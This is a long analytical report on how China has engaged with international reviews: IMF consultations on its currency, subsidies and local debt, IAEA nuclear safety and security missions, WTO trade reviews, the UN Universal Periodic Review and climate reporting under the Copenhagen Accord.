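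The IMF's next estimate came in July 2026, when its annual report on external balances put the 2025 surplus at 3.8% of GDP and the gap at 3%. Those figures imply an undervaluation of about 21%, according to *The Renminbi Appears to be Undervalued by 30 Percent* by Brad Setser (2026), an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. In October, Krishna Srinivasan, who heads the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, gave the range as 17.3% to 25.3% in an interview in Bangkok, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported.

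China's central bank had answered a week earlier, on 8 October 2026, in a statement that Yicai Global published as *PBOC's View on the RMB Exchange Rate*. The bank argues that economists have no established method for finding the right level of a currency, and that citing estimates of that level as "official evidence" of undervaluation misuses them. China seems to have worried in 2007 too that other governments would use an IMF finding to justify action against it. This time it published a long rebuttal, in a year when it had already let the IMF publish the first estimate.

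The central bank also uses the IMF's advice when it supports the bank's position. 中财网's *IMF警告：中国刺激力度不足 人民币实际低估超21%* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance site, notes that the bank had recently stressed that the IMF's priority is domestic demand, not appreciation for its own sake. That reading is fair but incomplete. IMF staff want the adjustment to come mainly from stronger domestic demand, but they expect the real exchange rate to rise as a result and regard that rise as part of the solution.

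#### Industrial policy

IMF staff define industrial policy as support that favours some sectors over others. They estimate that China's grants, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land came to about 4% of GDP in 2023. State aid in the European Union was about 1.5% of GDP in 2022, though staff warn that the figures are not fully comparable. They want China to cut unwarranted support by about 2% of GDP over the medium term because they believe such support draws money and workers away from more productive firms and oversupplies some export markets.

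IMF staff took much of their data from companies listed on stock exchanges and extended the results to all firms. Chinese officials replied that unlisted firms receive relatively less support, which would make the total too high. Staff had conceded this in a footnote, where they also said they had left out several kinds of support for lack of data, including money from government investment funds. Those omissions would make the total too low. Neither side knows the net effect, but China has the records needed to calculate it.

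Zhang's statement also complains of "double standards", since the United States and Europe subsidise industry too. This is true but does not answer the staff's claim that the policy harms China's own economy. On that point, the statement argues that well-designed support raises innovation and productivity. It also cites some restraint, such as ending export tax rebates for more than 200 products, including solar equipment, from April 2026. Officials told staff that they would curb local subsidies that conflict with national priorities but keep supporting the priority sectors.

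#### Stimulus

China raised its official budget deficit from 3% to 4% of GDP in 2025. Staff welcomed the increase but called its support for growth "modest", a word Zhang's statement objects to.

China and IMF staff disagreed about fiscal policy for 2026. Under current plans, staff expected it to tighten by 0.3% of GDP, measured by the budget balance excluding interest payments and the effects of the business cycle. They recommended loosening it by 0.5% of GDP instead, a difference of 0.8% of GDP. They estimated that this would raise GDP by 0.6 percentage points and inflation by nearly 0.2 percentage points.

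The two sides disagree more about what the government should spend on than about how much it should spend. IMF staff recommended raising rural pensions and health spending so that families feel less need to save, and paying for part of this by cutting inefficient investment and subsidies. Chinese officials said that social spending should grow only as development and the public finances allow. They attributed much of the high saving rate to culture and demography, which government spending cannot change quickly. The officials preferred measures such as subsidised trade-ins of household goods, for which the government set aside RMB 300 billion in 2025. Staff thought the trade-ins would mostly bring forward purchases that people would have made later.

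#### Property and local debt

Chinese developers commonly sell flats before they build them, so when a developer runs out of money, families may be left paying for unfinished homes. Housing investment fell from 12.3% of GDP in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025, and more than half of private developers were in financial distress. IMF staff wanted the government to let unviable developers fail and to use central funds to finish the homes or compensate the buyers.

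Officials were more optimistic. They said their programme for steering bank loans to viable projects had improved the delivery of homes, and Zhang's statement lists the "successful completion" of pre-sold housing among the signs of market recovery. Staff believed a large stock of unfinished homes remained. The dispute is about physical facts, but staff had no building-by-building count and had to estimate the cost of completion from company accounts, official floorspace figures and reported investment plans.

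In the dispute over debt, by contrast, the two sides largely agree on what debt exists but classify it differently. Local governments in China set up companies, called local government financing vehicles, to borrow for roads and other projects. The Chinese government counts their debt as government debt only where a local government has explicitly backed it. IMF staff count it wherever the borrower in practice works for the government and could not cover its own costs. By the staff's figures, the vehicles' debt is about four times the Ministry of Finance's estimate of "hidden debt".

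China has acted on part of the problem. In 2024 it began a programme to replace RMB 10 trillion of hidden debt with official local government bonds, which carry lower interest, and by September 2025 it had replaced about RMB 4 trillion. It has also removed about 71% of roughly 18,000 financing vehicles from its official list, saying they now operate as ordinary companies. IMF staff doubted that many of them had changed, and warned that looser monitoring could let the borrowing start again.

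#### Artificial intelligence

The consultation also touched on AI. Staff advised China to lower barriers to competition, build technical skill inside government, keep legislation up to date and strengthen support for workers displaced by AI. Officials replied that they expected AI to raise productivity considerably. The advice concerned growth and jobs, and staff did not assess how well China's AI regulators do their work.

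### What a government may delete

A government that consents to publication can first ask the IMF to remove information that could move markets, such as a bank's undisclosed weakness, and references to policies that the government intends to adopt but has not yet announced. It can also have factual errors corrected. Political embarrassment is not a sufficient reason for removal.

The cover of the report on China carries a standard notice about these rules. Neither the notice nor the published text shows whether China had anything removed. But any deletions left the main criticisms in place. The report still contains an estimate that the currency is undervalued by 16%, a debt figure far above the official one and a warning that lenient rules may hide bad loans.

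The power to refuse publication altogether could matter more, because staff who expect a government to use it may soften their language in advance. Outsiders cannot measure this, but the bluntness of the 2025 report suggests that any such effect was limited.

### Complaints about Chinese data

Staff rated the data China provides as "broadly adequate for surveillance", with some shortcomings. Given how much of the report rests on the staff's own estimates, this seems generous. They listed several gaps:

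- China does not publish quarterly GDP broken down by type of spending, so outsiders cannot easily see whether growth comes from consumption, investment or exports.
- It lacks full figures for public bodies that operate outside the budget, including the financing vehicles.
- It has not fully explained why customs records of trade differ from the trade figures in its balance of payments, the accounts of its dealings with the rest of the world.
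- It does not break down investment income in the way international standards require.

Officials promised more detail on the last point in March 2026. They maintained that measuring GDP by production is the right approach for China and had no immediate plans to publish more on spending.

In *The World Should Not Ignore China's Undervalued Currency*, Setser (2026) thinks that China's external figures are seriously wrong. China reports a $125 billion deficit on investment income although it owns about $4 trillion more abroad than it owes, and Setser writes that nobody, including the IMF, can explain this. After correcting for that and for unusually large gold imports, Setser estimates the surplus at about 6% of GDP and the currency's undervaluation at 30% to 35%. The suspicion is reasonable because a creditor of that size would normally earn income on its assets, but the size of the correction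 depends on Setser's own assumptions.

If Setser is right, a country can undergo a review every year and still keep basic information from the reviewers. When official figures for local debt and subsidies were missing, IMF staff could make their own estimates because thousands of Chinese companies publish accounts or issue bonds. They have no comparable way to estimate what the state's foreign assets earn.

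### Banks and money laundering

The IMF also examines members' financial systems in separate, more detailed reviews. China had its third in 2025, after reviews published in 2011 and 2017. Staff tested whether 55 banks could survive a severe economic shock and whether 111 could survive a sudden withdrawal of funds. They found the largest banks resilient and the smaller ones weaker. They criticized regulators more sharply for letting banks delay admitting losses on loans to developers, local governments and small businesses. Staff asked China to end the practice, to give supervisors more independence and staff, and to decide which agency is in charge when a bank fails. Chinese officials answered that new rules on classifying loans had already made banks' accounts much more transparent.

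The consultation that December added a paragraph on money laundering, the subject on which the IMF had led the FATF's evaluation in 2018. Staff acknowledged the new law but asked for further reforms to cover China's own politically exposed persons, a gap the FATF's assessors had found seven years earlier. They also asked for concrete steps to make the register of company owners work and continued efforts to establish general legal requirements for targeted financial sanctions. The last request suggests that staff did not think the 2025 law had fully closed the gap on sanctions. In June 2025, the IMF had held a training course to prepare Chinese officials for their next FATF evaluation.

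### How much has the advice changed?

IMF staff called China's response to their past advice "mixed". China has followed the advice on several substantive points. It cut interest rates, widened the deficit, published figures on hidden local debt and put new capital into four large state banks. It also began raising the retirement age over 15 years, by three years for all men and for women in white-collar jobs, and by five years for women in blue-collar jobs.

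China had strong domestic reasons for most of these steps. Its labour force is shrinking, and any finance ministry in its position would have considered raising the retirement age. The IMF probably contributed more through years of technical work than through any one report. Between 2011 and 2025 it held well over 100 workshops, courses and advisory missions for Chinese officials, on subjects from value-added tax to bank failures. A course in October 2023 covered the fiscal risks of local governments, about a year before China announced its debt programme. This does not prove that the IMF influenced policy, but Chinese officials presumably find the training useful, since they keep asking for it.

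The clearest case of China accepting IMF advice concerns exchange rate transparency. In its October 2026 statement, the central bank announced that China would start reporting its foreign exchange operations to the IMF in 2027, citing the IMF's call for greater transparency. China rarely credits a foreign institution so directly. The IMF had included this data in a 2024 review of what it asks of members, so China could comply without seeming to give in to a demand aimed at China alone.

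Even so, the data may leave out the transactions that matter most. In its statement, the central bank says it phased out regular intervention from 2017. Setser believes that state-owned commercial banks now buy about $50 billion of foreign currency a month, perhaps on the central bank's behalf. A report limited to the central bank's own trades would omit these purchases.

China also wants a larger role in the IMF, which helps explain why it keeps cooperating with the reviews. According to 第一财经, Li Qiang met Georgieva in Xiamen on 2 December 2026 and asked for faster reform of quotas, the shares that largely determine each member's votes. He also asked for an objective and fair review of the SDR, whose basket has included the renminbi since 2016.

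But the IMF has had little success in changing the policies that Beijing treats as central. China continues to manage its currency and to subsidise the industries it considers strategic. It has increased household support slightly but declined the larger shift that IMF staff recommend. In October 2026, Srinivasan said that the stimulus announced the previous month was still far from sufficient. The IMF cannot fine China or put it on a list, and China does not need its loans, so ignoring the advice does Beijing little harm beyond some bad publicity. The mild consequences probably also help explain why China allows publication.

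## What have IAEA missions to China's nuclear regulator examined, and what followed?

The IAEA has reviewed China's nuclear regulator in three IRRS missions, in 2010, 2016 and 2025. The first team made 79 recommendations and suggestions, and the second closed 71 of them. Both reports are public in full. The 2025 team praised the regulator as capable and independent but warned that it would need many more trained staff. The government planned to publish that report too, but it is unclear whether it has.

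### How a mission proceeds

The IAEA describes a process that can take more than five years from the first request to the last visit:

1. The government asks for a mission. The IAEA may suggest one to a country that it thinks would benefit, but it cannot insist.
2. Six to nine months before the visit, the team leader and IAEA staff meet the regulator to agree on the scope. A full-scope mission covers ten core subjects, including the government's own responsibilities, licensing, inspection, enforcement and emergency planning. The overlap between safety and security is an optional extra.
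3. The regulator completes its self-assessment, attaches evidence and drafts a plan to fix the faults it has found.
4. The team visits and checks the self-assessment through interviews and observation.
5. The team writes up its findings. A recommendation concerns something that the IAEA's safety requirements demand, while a suggestion draws on the IAEA's guides and is less pressing. The team also lists good practices that other countries might copy.
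6. The host gets a preliminary report before the team leaves, and then has a few weeks to correct errors of fact. The IAEA aims to send the final version within two months of receiving those corrections.
7. Two to four years later, a follow-up team goes through the old findings one by one and decides which to close.

The host government decides whether the public can read a mission's report. Under the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines for the Preparation and Conduct* (2013), the agency would publish a report after 90 days unless the government asked it not to. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) replaced that document, and the agency's current description of the process only encourages hosts to publish.

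The host also has some influence over the choice of reviewers because the IAEA consults it during recruitment, though the 2013 guidelines bar the host's own nationals from the team.

### The three missions

| | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18–30 July | 28 August–8 September | 29 June–11 July |
| Team | 22 | 14 | 24 |
| Leader | Mike Weightman, Britain's chief nuclear inspector | Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian regulator | Mark Foy, a former British chief nuclear inspector |
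| Reactors operating in China | 10 | 32 | 59 |
| Scope | Most civilian facilities, but not transport, medical exposure or nuclear security | Follow-up, plus environmental monitoring and lessons from the Fukushima accident | Full scope, plus the overlap with nuclear security |

The IAEA had sent an earlier type of review team to China in 2000 and a follow-up in 2004, and in 2010 Weightman's team checked what China had done about their advice. The 2010 team included 17 regulators from 15 countries. Besides the power plant, fuel factory and hospital mentioned earlier, they visited a maker of reactor components in Shanghai, Tsinghua University, an irradiation company in Tianjin and a waste disposal site in Guangdong.

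The 2016 follow-up mission was smaller. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016), the team worked from a Beijing hotel and observed regulatory work at the Fuqing nuclear power plant and a radiation technology company. Five of its 11 regulators had served on the 2010 team, so they could compare what officials told them with what they had seen.

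In 2025 China widened the review's scope to include transport and medical exposure. The reviewers watched the NNSA's inspectors at a transport facility, a hospital and five other kinds of site. They examined security only where it overlaps with safety regulation. The IAEA also lists an observer from Japan, which had been in a dispute with China since 2023 over the release of treated water from Fukushima.

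Even a "full scope" mission covers only civilian nuclear activities. None of the missions reviewed the safety of China's weapons programme, and Chinese officials told the 2016 team that their planned safety law would cover only civilian facilities. The reviewers also did not check stocks of nuclear material against China's declarations, which is the job of safeguards inspectors.

China was slow to invite the teams back. The follow-up mission came six years after the first, although the 2013 guidelines warn that a follow-up may be less useful after more than four years. In 2016 the team asked for the next full review within ten years of the first, by July 2020, and the IAEA repeated this in its public statement. China hosted that review five years late. The pandemic probably explains much of that delay, since China closed its borders for almost three years, but it does not explain the late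 follow-up.

### How many findings China resolved

| | Recommendations | Suggestions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Made in 2010 | 39 | 40 | 79 |
| Closed in 2016 | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Closed in 2016 on the strength of progress so far | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Still open after 2016 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

China's closure rate was therefore about 90%. The IAEA reports an average of just under 85% for follow-up missions from 2018 to 2022, with individual countries ranging from 50% to 98%. China had more time than most hosts to do the work, and both reports on China warn against comparing these counts across countries. The rate suggests that China took the exercise seriously, but not that its regulator is better than average.

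The 2016 team checked what officials told it. The NNSA cited joint meetings with the health ministry, and a notice dividing radiation monitoring in medicine between them, as progress on their overlap over workers' exposure to radiation. But when team members visited the radiation company, they learned that a third body, the State Administration of Work Safety, had recently taken over some of the health ministry's duties and was not coordinating with the NNSA. The team left both findings on this subject open.

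It also left open a recommendation on radioactive waste. China had plans for the next few years and for particular kinds of waste, but no overall strategy for the very long term. The reviewers asked, for example, who would monitor a closed waste site if the company that ran it ceased to exist.

The NNSA could not solve either of these problems alone, and the same was true of the missing safety law, which also stayed open. China is not unusual in this, as the IAEA finds that new laws, waste strategies and coordination between agencies are among the subjects that follow-up teams most often leave open.

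### The nuclear safety law

The IAEA's interest in a Chinese nuclear safety law goes back at least to its 2004 follow-up. By 2010 China had rules on most subjects, but the reviewers found them scattered over many documents and "somewhat out of date" for a country building reactors so fast. They recommended that the government speed up work on two laws, a Nuclear Safety Act and an Atomic Energy Act. At the time, China planned to pass the Nuclear Safety Act within three years.

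The 2010 team complained that the government had set up the NNSA as "a name rather than a real body", without the structure or powers over staff that a growing industry would need. It found no problem with the regulator's independence, because the NNSA belonged to the environment ministry, which had no role in promoting nuclear power. The team therefore did not ask for a law to secure that independence.

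By 2016 the team's advice centred on the regulator's independence. The reviewers wanted the law to separate the NNSA from anyone whose interests might unduly influence its decisions, and to give operators the main responsibility for safety. They also warned that the Atomic Energy Act must not restrict the regulator's powers. The China Atomic Energy Authority, which the team described as an advocate for the nuclear industry, was drafting that act.

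The team could not read the current draft of the Nuclear Safety Act. The NNSA had sent its own version to the legislature in 2013, but a legislative committee had since rewritten it, and officials would not share the new text because it was not yet public. They assured the team that it still covered independence, transparency and operators' responsibility. The reviewers kept the main recommendation open, which seems right. They were more generous with two narrower findings about operators' responsibility, which they closed because the draft dealt with them, although the legislature could still have changed it.

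The legislature passed the Nuclear Safety Law on 1 September 2017, and it took effect on 1 January 2018. The law largely matches what the 2016 IAEA team wanted on two of the three points. Operators bear full responsibility for nuclear safety, and a separate chapter covers public information and participation.

The law is weaker on regulatory independence. It lists "independent regulation" among its principles and puts the State Council's nuclear safety department in charge of supervision. But the NNSA remains inside the environment ministry under a vice minister, and the departments responsible for energy and the nuclear industry keep some safety duties. The law also leaves military nuclear safety to separate rules.

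The IAEA sets a fairly modest standard for independence. The promoters of nuclear power must not be able to overrule the regulator, but the regulator may answer to the government. A Chinese ministry under Communist Party leadership can meet that standard. In July 2025 Foy credited China with "a capable and independent regulatory body", and the IAEA's summary of the mission does not mention independence among the improvements needed. The IAEA did ask China to keep its departmental rules and guides in line with the latest IAEA standards. The summary does not explain how the team tested independence, so the full report would be useful.

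The Atomic Energy Act took much longer. According to the IAEA, the draft passed its second review in the legislature in April 2025, and the agency sent a legislative assistance mission the following month. The legislature adopted the law that September, 15 years after the 2010 team asked the government to speed it up.

The reviews probably helped the NNSA argue its case over the Nuclear Safety Act, but had less effect on the law's timing. China was already planning a safety law before the 2010 mission, and the Fukushima accident of March 2011 gave it a far stronger reason to act. The NNSA asked the 2016 team to discuss the draft, and the reviewers recommended that the Act alone should govern safety. This was useful to the NNSA, which was negotiating with a rival agency over who would control what.

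### Staff for a growing fleet

The 2010 team thought the NNSA had too few people and could not pay enough to attract experienced ones. It made separate recommendations on money and staff, on flexibility in hiring and on training. Six years later the numbers had changed a great deal:

| | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Headquarters departments for nuclear safety | 59 | 85 |
| Regional offices | 100 | 331 |
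| Technical support centre | 162 | 600 |
| Total | 321 | 1,016 |
| Operating reactors | 10 | 32 |

The 2016 team closed all three recommendations. It reported that the pay gap with the nuclear industry had narrowed and that a vacancy at the NNSA might attract hundreds of applications. But the NNSA had about 32 people for each operating reactor in both years, so hiring had only kept pace with the growth in reactors. This ratio is crude because the staff also oversee building sites, hospitals and thousands of radiation sources. Headquarters staff, who make the main decisions, grew by less than half.

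Jammal warned in 2016 that China's "unparalleled expansion" would keep testing the regulator. At the time, China aimed to have about 90 reactors in operation or under construction by 2020. It reached that total later than planned, which gave the NNSA some extra time to recruit.

Staffing was nevertheless a problem again in 2025. The mission held a special discussion on the staff shortage caused by the surge in reactors, and Foy said that China would have to recruit and train a significant number of additional regulators. The team also recognised the government's support in providing staff and money. Without a staffing figure for 2025, outsiders cannot tell how serious the shortage is. Closing a recommendation means that a country had dealt with the problem when the team visited, but the problem can return in an industry growing this fast.

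The state-run Global Times' *China's environment authority adds nuclear power safety divisions amid industry expansion* (2026) reports that the ministry has since added departments for the safety of reactor construction and of reactor operation. Recruitment notices for the 2027 civil service exam revealed the new departments. The change fits the IAEA's advice, but the number of new reactors would explain it just as well. China had 59 commercial reactors at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), so most of the extra work is still to come as it finishes the reactors it is building.

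### The 2025 report and the headlines

In July 2025 the IAEA expected to deliver the final report in about three months and said the Chinese government planned to make it public. By early December 2026 there was no readily available English copy, although IRRS teams write their reports in English. China may have released it less prominently or in translation.

Other hosts can publish their reports much more quickly. Japan hosted an IRRS mission in January and February 2026. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) records that the IAEA sent the report on 6 May. The Authority had posted it on its website by 13 May.

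China's earlier record suggests that the 2025 report may still be published. In 2016 Chinese officials told the IAEA that they planned to publish only the executive summary of that year's report, but the full text is now on the agency's website, including the passage about the draft law that officials would not show. If the 2025 report is never published, China will have let reviewers cover more than before but been less open about the review.

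Most people know the mission through press coverage. The Xinhua story *IAEA highly commends China's nuclear, radiation safety regulation* (Zheng and Gao, 2025) relied on the environment ministry's account and led with the praise. A China Daily article under the same headline (Hou, 2025) opened with the experts' compliments on the NNSA's digital and AI tools. The newspaper returned to those compliments six weeks later in *China's use of digital, AI tools praised by intl body* (Hou, 2025). They concerned the regulator's use of AI in its work, not China's regulation of AI.

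The trade press emphasized a different part of the same announcement, and World Nuclear News put the staffing warning in its headline, *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*. Chinese coverage did include some of the criticism. China Daily (2025), for instance, reported the advice to align rules with IAEA standards. Chinese reporters also didn't have to distort anything to write a flattering headline, because the IAEA's own statement opens with China's "significant progress" and innovative tools and mentions staffing only in the second paragraph.

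### The security missions

The IAEA also runs the International Physical Protection Advisory Service, a peer review of how a country guards its nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage. China hosted its first such mission in August and September 2017. *International Atomic Energy Agency agency commends China's nuclear security*, an article on the industry website Electricity Forum, describes a team of eight led by Joseph Sandoval of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The team visited the Fangjiashan plant in Zhejiang to examine its security.

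China thus let an employee of a US weapons laboratory examine how it protects a nuclear plant, which was arguably bolder than hosting any of the IRRS missions. But outsiders learned little about what the team found. China Daily's *UN nuclear watchdog conducts first security advisory mission in China* mentions emerging challenges in managing nuclear security and advice to make laws faster, but identifies no particular weakness. The IAEA normally keeps these reports confidential because a list of a plant's weak points would help a thief or saboteur.

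A 12-day follow-up mission ended in July 2026. Xinhua, citing the China Atomic Energy Authority, reported that the team had found improvement across the whole system and several good practices worth sharing. The team also assessed the protection of a small modular reactor, the first mission of this kind to do so. The story gives no recommendations. The team may have made few, but the public cannot check. By contrast, anyone can read the 2010 and 2016 safety reports and see which problems the reviewers left open.

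### Disagreement and praise

China's public reaction to the safety missions has been consistently friendly. In 2016 Li Ganjie, then head of the NNSA, called China's nuclear regulation open, transparent and "fully in line with international practice". In 2025 Dong Baotong, then in the same post, promised further improvements and described a system that meets international standards and suits national conditions. Neither contested a finding in the IAEA's statements.

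A host that can quietly ignore advice has little reason to dispute it in public. The 2010 team suggested that a single agency carry out the national strategy for waste disposal. China decided against having one agency do everything, and the 2016 team closed the suggestion anyway because Chinese rules made the operator of each disposal site responsible for its safety.

One sentence in the 2010 report may reflect a disagreement between the reviewers and the Chinese side. In a passage criticising the overlap between the NNSA and the health ministry, the sentence describes the duplication as "better for radiation protection". It contradicts the suggestion that follows and reads like a comment from the Chinese side, although the report does not attribute it to anyone.

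Invited missions may tend towards praise, as critics suspect, because the host helps choose the team, supplies most of the evidence and can decline to invite it back. Reviewers may also have conflicting interests. Regulators from Pakistan, whose operating power reactors all came from China, served on all three teams. One was deputy leader in 2010, and the head of Pakistan's regulator was one of the two leaders in 2025, according to Russia's nuclear regulator (Rostechnadzor, 2025). Although a buyer of Chinese reactors has good reason to want strict Chinese regulation, it also has some reason not to offend its supplier.

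Some of the praise has little substance. The 2016 team called the NNSA's use of the messaging services QQ and WeChat a good practice, noting that staff in one group exchanged about 1,000 messages a day. The IAEA now has a policy on when teams may call something a good practice, and a lesser category for good work that falls short of that standard.

But the two full reports contain far more criticism than the press statements made at the end of the missions. Many of the recommendations were specific enough for a later team to check, and the 2016 reviewers refused to close several for lack of evidence.

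When the 2010 team asked for more staff, more money, a stronger legal position and better cooperation from other ministries, it was asking the rest of the government to help the NNSA. The NNSA must have been glad to hear this, so its welcome for these findings doesn't show that it would accept criticism of its own work. But the team also told the NNSA that it needed to get better at checking companies' safety calculations independently, and that people other than the applicant's own experts should verify them. China let the IAEA publish this criticism of how well the NNSA could do its central job.

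## Does China behave differently when a review is politically sensitive?

China becomes much more defensive when a review is politically sensitive, but it usually still takes part. It took part in ten years of a trade review that applied to no other country, and it has appeared before the UN Human Rights Council four times. In these reviews it declined to answer questions in writing, dismissed whole categories of criticism and, according to its critics, tried to limit what they could say. In reviews of fuel subsidies and failing banks, where other countries faced the same questions, China allowed harsh findings much as it had with the FATF and the IAEA.

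### Two reviews of the same trade policy

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. Other members doubted that it would keep all its promises, so Section 18 of its accession protocol created a Transitional Review Mechanism, unlike anything earlier members had faced. Sixteen WTO councils and committees, on subjects from farm trade to patents, would each examine China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final round in the tenth year. They reported to the General Council, the WTO's main standing body, which could make recommendations to China.

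China did roughly what the protocol required and little more. It sent delegates to the meetings and supplied the information listed in an annex, though often late. When the United States, the European Union and Japan sent questions in advance, Chinese delegates maintained that the protocol did not oblige them to answer in writing. They replied orally and resisted attempts to draw conclusions from the discussion. The committees mostly sent short factual reports, with the minutes attached, to the General Council, which made no recommendations.

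The questions and minutes are public, so anyone can see what other members complained about. But the WTO never reached an agreed judgement on whether China had kept its promises. China also withheld some of the most important data. It first notified the WTO of its subsidies in 2006, more than four years after joining, and left out local government subsidies until 2016.

China's ordinary Trade Policy Reviews have gone much better. Every WTO member undergoes these reviews, the largest traders now every three years. The WTO's secretariat and the government under review each write a report, and other members send written questions before a meeting in Geneva. The WTO publishes both reports and the minutes. China had its first review in 2006 and its ninth in July 2024. Members have sent China well over a thousand written questions in a single round, and it has replied in writing.

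From 2006 to 2011, the WTO's Trade Policy Review and transitional review of China ran side by side. Many of the same governments put many of the same complaints to the same Chinese ministry, but China answered in writing only in the Trade Policy Review. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the record offers, though the two reviews also differed in legal risk. WTO rules bar members from using a Trade Policy Review to enforce obligations or as the basis for a legal dispute, and the transitional review carried no such assurance. China may therefore have been guarding against legal disputes as well as objecting to special treatment.

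Written answers can also leave out a great deal. In 2024 the secretariat reported that it could not get a clear picture of China's support for industries such as electric vehicles, steel and semiconductors. IMF staff had the same trouble with Chinese subsidies.

### The Universal Periodic Review

The UN Human Rights Council reviews each UN member's human rights record about once every five years. Other governments, rather than independent experts, make the recommendations. The country under review decides which to accept, but it cannot stop the UN from publishing the ones it dislikes.

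China's fourth review took place in Geneva on 23 January 2024. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2024) records statements by 161 delegations and lists 428 recommendations with the countries that made them. China replied to every recommendation in an addendum dated 31 May (UN Human Rights Council, 2024).

| China's reply | Number | Example |
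|---|---:|---|
| Accepted | 290 | Consider ratifying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (Latvia) |
| Partially accepted | 8 | Respond positively to UN experts' pending requests to visit (Latvia) |
| Noted | 32 | Ratify the same covenant (Croatia and five others) |
| Rejected | 98 | Permit the UN unhindered access, particularly in Xinjiang and Tibet (United States) |

The total of 290 makes China look more receptive than it was. China listed 26 of these recommendations as "accepted and already implemented", which commits it to nothing new. One was Canada's call to ensure Hong Kong meets its obligations under the covenant. Canada meant this as a criticism, but China replied that Hong Kong always complies. Other accepted recommendations were hardly criticisms. The news report *At UN, China sharply rebuked, by some, over rights record* noted that Iran had urged China to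 "continue to protect the cultural rights of ethnic minorities".

China also accepted a smaller share of recommendations in its latest review than in 2018. ISHR's *Latest UN review displays China's disregard for human rights, UN findings*, an article by a Geneva campaign group, puts the rejection rate at about 30%, up from 18% in 2018. The 30% includes recommendations that China only noted; it rejected 23% outright. The number it accepted barely changed, from 284 to 290. Governments made 82 more recommendations than in 2018, and the number China declined rose by nearly as much.

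#### Requests for access

China's replies about visits are the most relevant to inspection because the recommendations ranged from very mild to very demanding. China accepted Peru's suggestion that it consider the possibility of inviting the UN's independent human rights experts. It only noted Luxembourg's call for a standing invitation, saying that each country should decide on such invitations independently. It rejected Norway's request for unhindered access, including to Xinjiang and Tibet, and wrote that it would not accept "so-called visits that will undermine China's sovereignty".

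Mexico asked China only to consider accepting requests for visits and to give the visitors access and information under their usual terms. China rejected that too, saying that visits should respect Chinese sovereignty and comply with Chinese law. So China would not let the visitors' own rules determine what they could see, though it did not refuse all visits.

#### The reasons for rejection

Some of China's rejections are ordinary policy disagreements. For example, it turned down about 20 recommendations on the death penalty, saying it would keep the punishment and apply it strictly and prudently. But in about a third of the rejections, China called the recommendation "based on false information" and almost never identified what was false.

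China went further over Xinjiang. In August 2022 the UN's human rights office concluded in an assessment that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups there might amount to crimes against humanity. In 2024 several countries asked China to carry out the assessment's recommendations. China replied that the assessment was "completely illegal and void" and that the Human Rights Council had rejected a draft decision about it. That draft only proposed holding a debate, and the Council's 19 to 17 vote against it in October 2022 did not decide whether the assessment was accurate.

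When the outcome of China's Universal Periodic Review was formally adopted in July 2024, China's responses to recommendations divided largely by the political alignment of the countries making them. Manley, in *UK Statement for Universal Periodic Review Adoption on China*, regretted that China had rejected every British recommendation. The Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, in *Statement by India under Agenda Item 6* (2024), expressed appreciation that China had accepted all three of India's. Farge (2024), in *China rejects key Western calls for human-rights reforms at U.N. meeting*, reported the same pattern across a wider group of countries. Western governments also asked for more difficult changes, so China's low acceptance rate for their proposals does not prove that it judged proposals by who made them.

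#### Complaints about the session

So many governments spoke in January that each had about 45 seconds. A delegation that praised China took as much time as one that criticized it. CIVICUS's *Chinese government rejects key human rights recommendations in latest UN review* (2024), a joint statement by human rights groups, blames an intense Chinese lobbying campaign for the many weak recommendations. In July, the Inquirer reported, observers again believed that China had pressed its supporters to fill the speaking time with praise. Many governments lobby before their reviews, and some of China's supporters presumably meant what they said. Still, lobbying on this scale can make criticism hard to notice in a review where every delegation's comment counts equally.

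Other complaints are more serious. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Chinese Government Rejects Key Human Rights Recommendations in Latest UN Review* describes intense intimidation of critics around the January session, and ISHR quotes a complaint that China tried to keep campaign groups out of the room. In a case from an earlier review, Chinese authorities detained Cao Shunli, an activist who was trying to travel to Geneva, in 2013. Cao died in custody in March 2014. Amnesty International's *China attempts to 'gaslight' international community at UN human rights review* (2024) calls this the most egregious example of how China excludes independent groups.

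None of the FATF, IMF or IAEA reviews led to a comparable accusation. Such an accusation matters because outside reviewers depend partly on local people who can contradict the government. Assessors of a bank regulator can talk to bankers, but few people in China could safely have given a foreign diplomat evidence about Xinjiang.

China says it took the exercise seriously. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says an interagency mechanism examined the recommendations one by one, and describes the 290 that China accepted as constructive and suited to national conditions. In Geneva, China's ambassador, Chen Xu, told other governments to stop using human rights as a weapon against China.

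### From verification to consultation on climate

China's position on climate reporting has changed considerably since the UN conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. Before the conference, China had promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40% to 45% from the 2005 level by 2020. American negotiators wanted outsiders to be able to verify that it kept this promise. China was willing to let other countries verify projects that they paid for, but it insisted on checking everything it funded itself and publishing the results.

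The dispute nearly prevented an agreement. On 17 December Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, offered American help in raising $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020 if all major economies accepted transparency. The next day Barack Obama agreed on compromise wording with Premier Wen Jiabao and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Under the Copenhagen Accord, developing countries would verify their own actions and report every two years. Their reports would be open to "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that would "ensure that national sovereignty is respected".

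Negotiators spent the next two years deciding what this meant. They agreed that a developing country would submit a report with an inventory of its emissions. A team of experts would analyse it in consultation with the government and publish a summary, and other governments could then ask questions. Nobody would discuss whether the country's policies were appropriate. The agreed terms described the process as non-intrusive and non-punitive. It was a mild form of peer review that gave no right to visit power stations or measure their emissions.

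Even so, China was slow to report. Its first report was due in December 2014 but arrived in January 2017, with an inventory for 2012. Two more followed, in 2019 and 2023. The reports were still a real gain in information, since China had previously published national inventories for only two years, 1994 and 2005.

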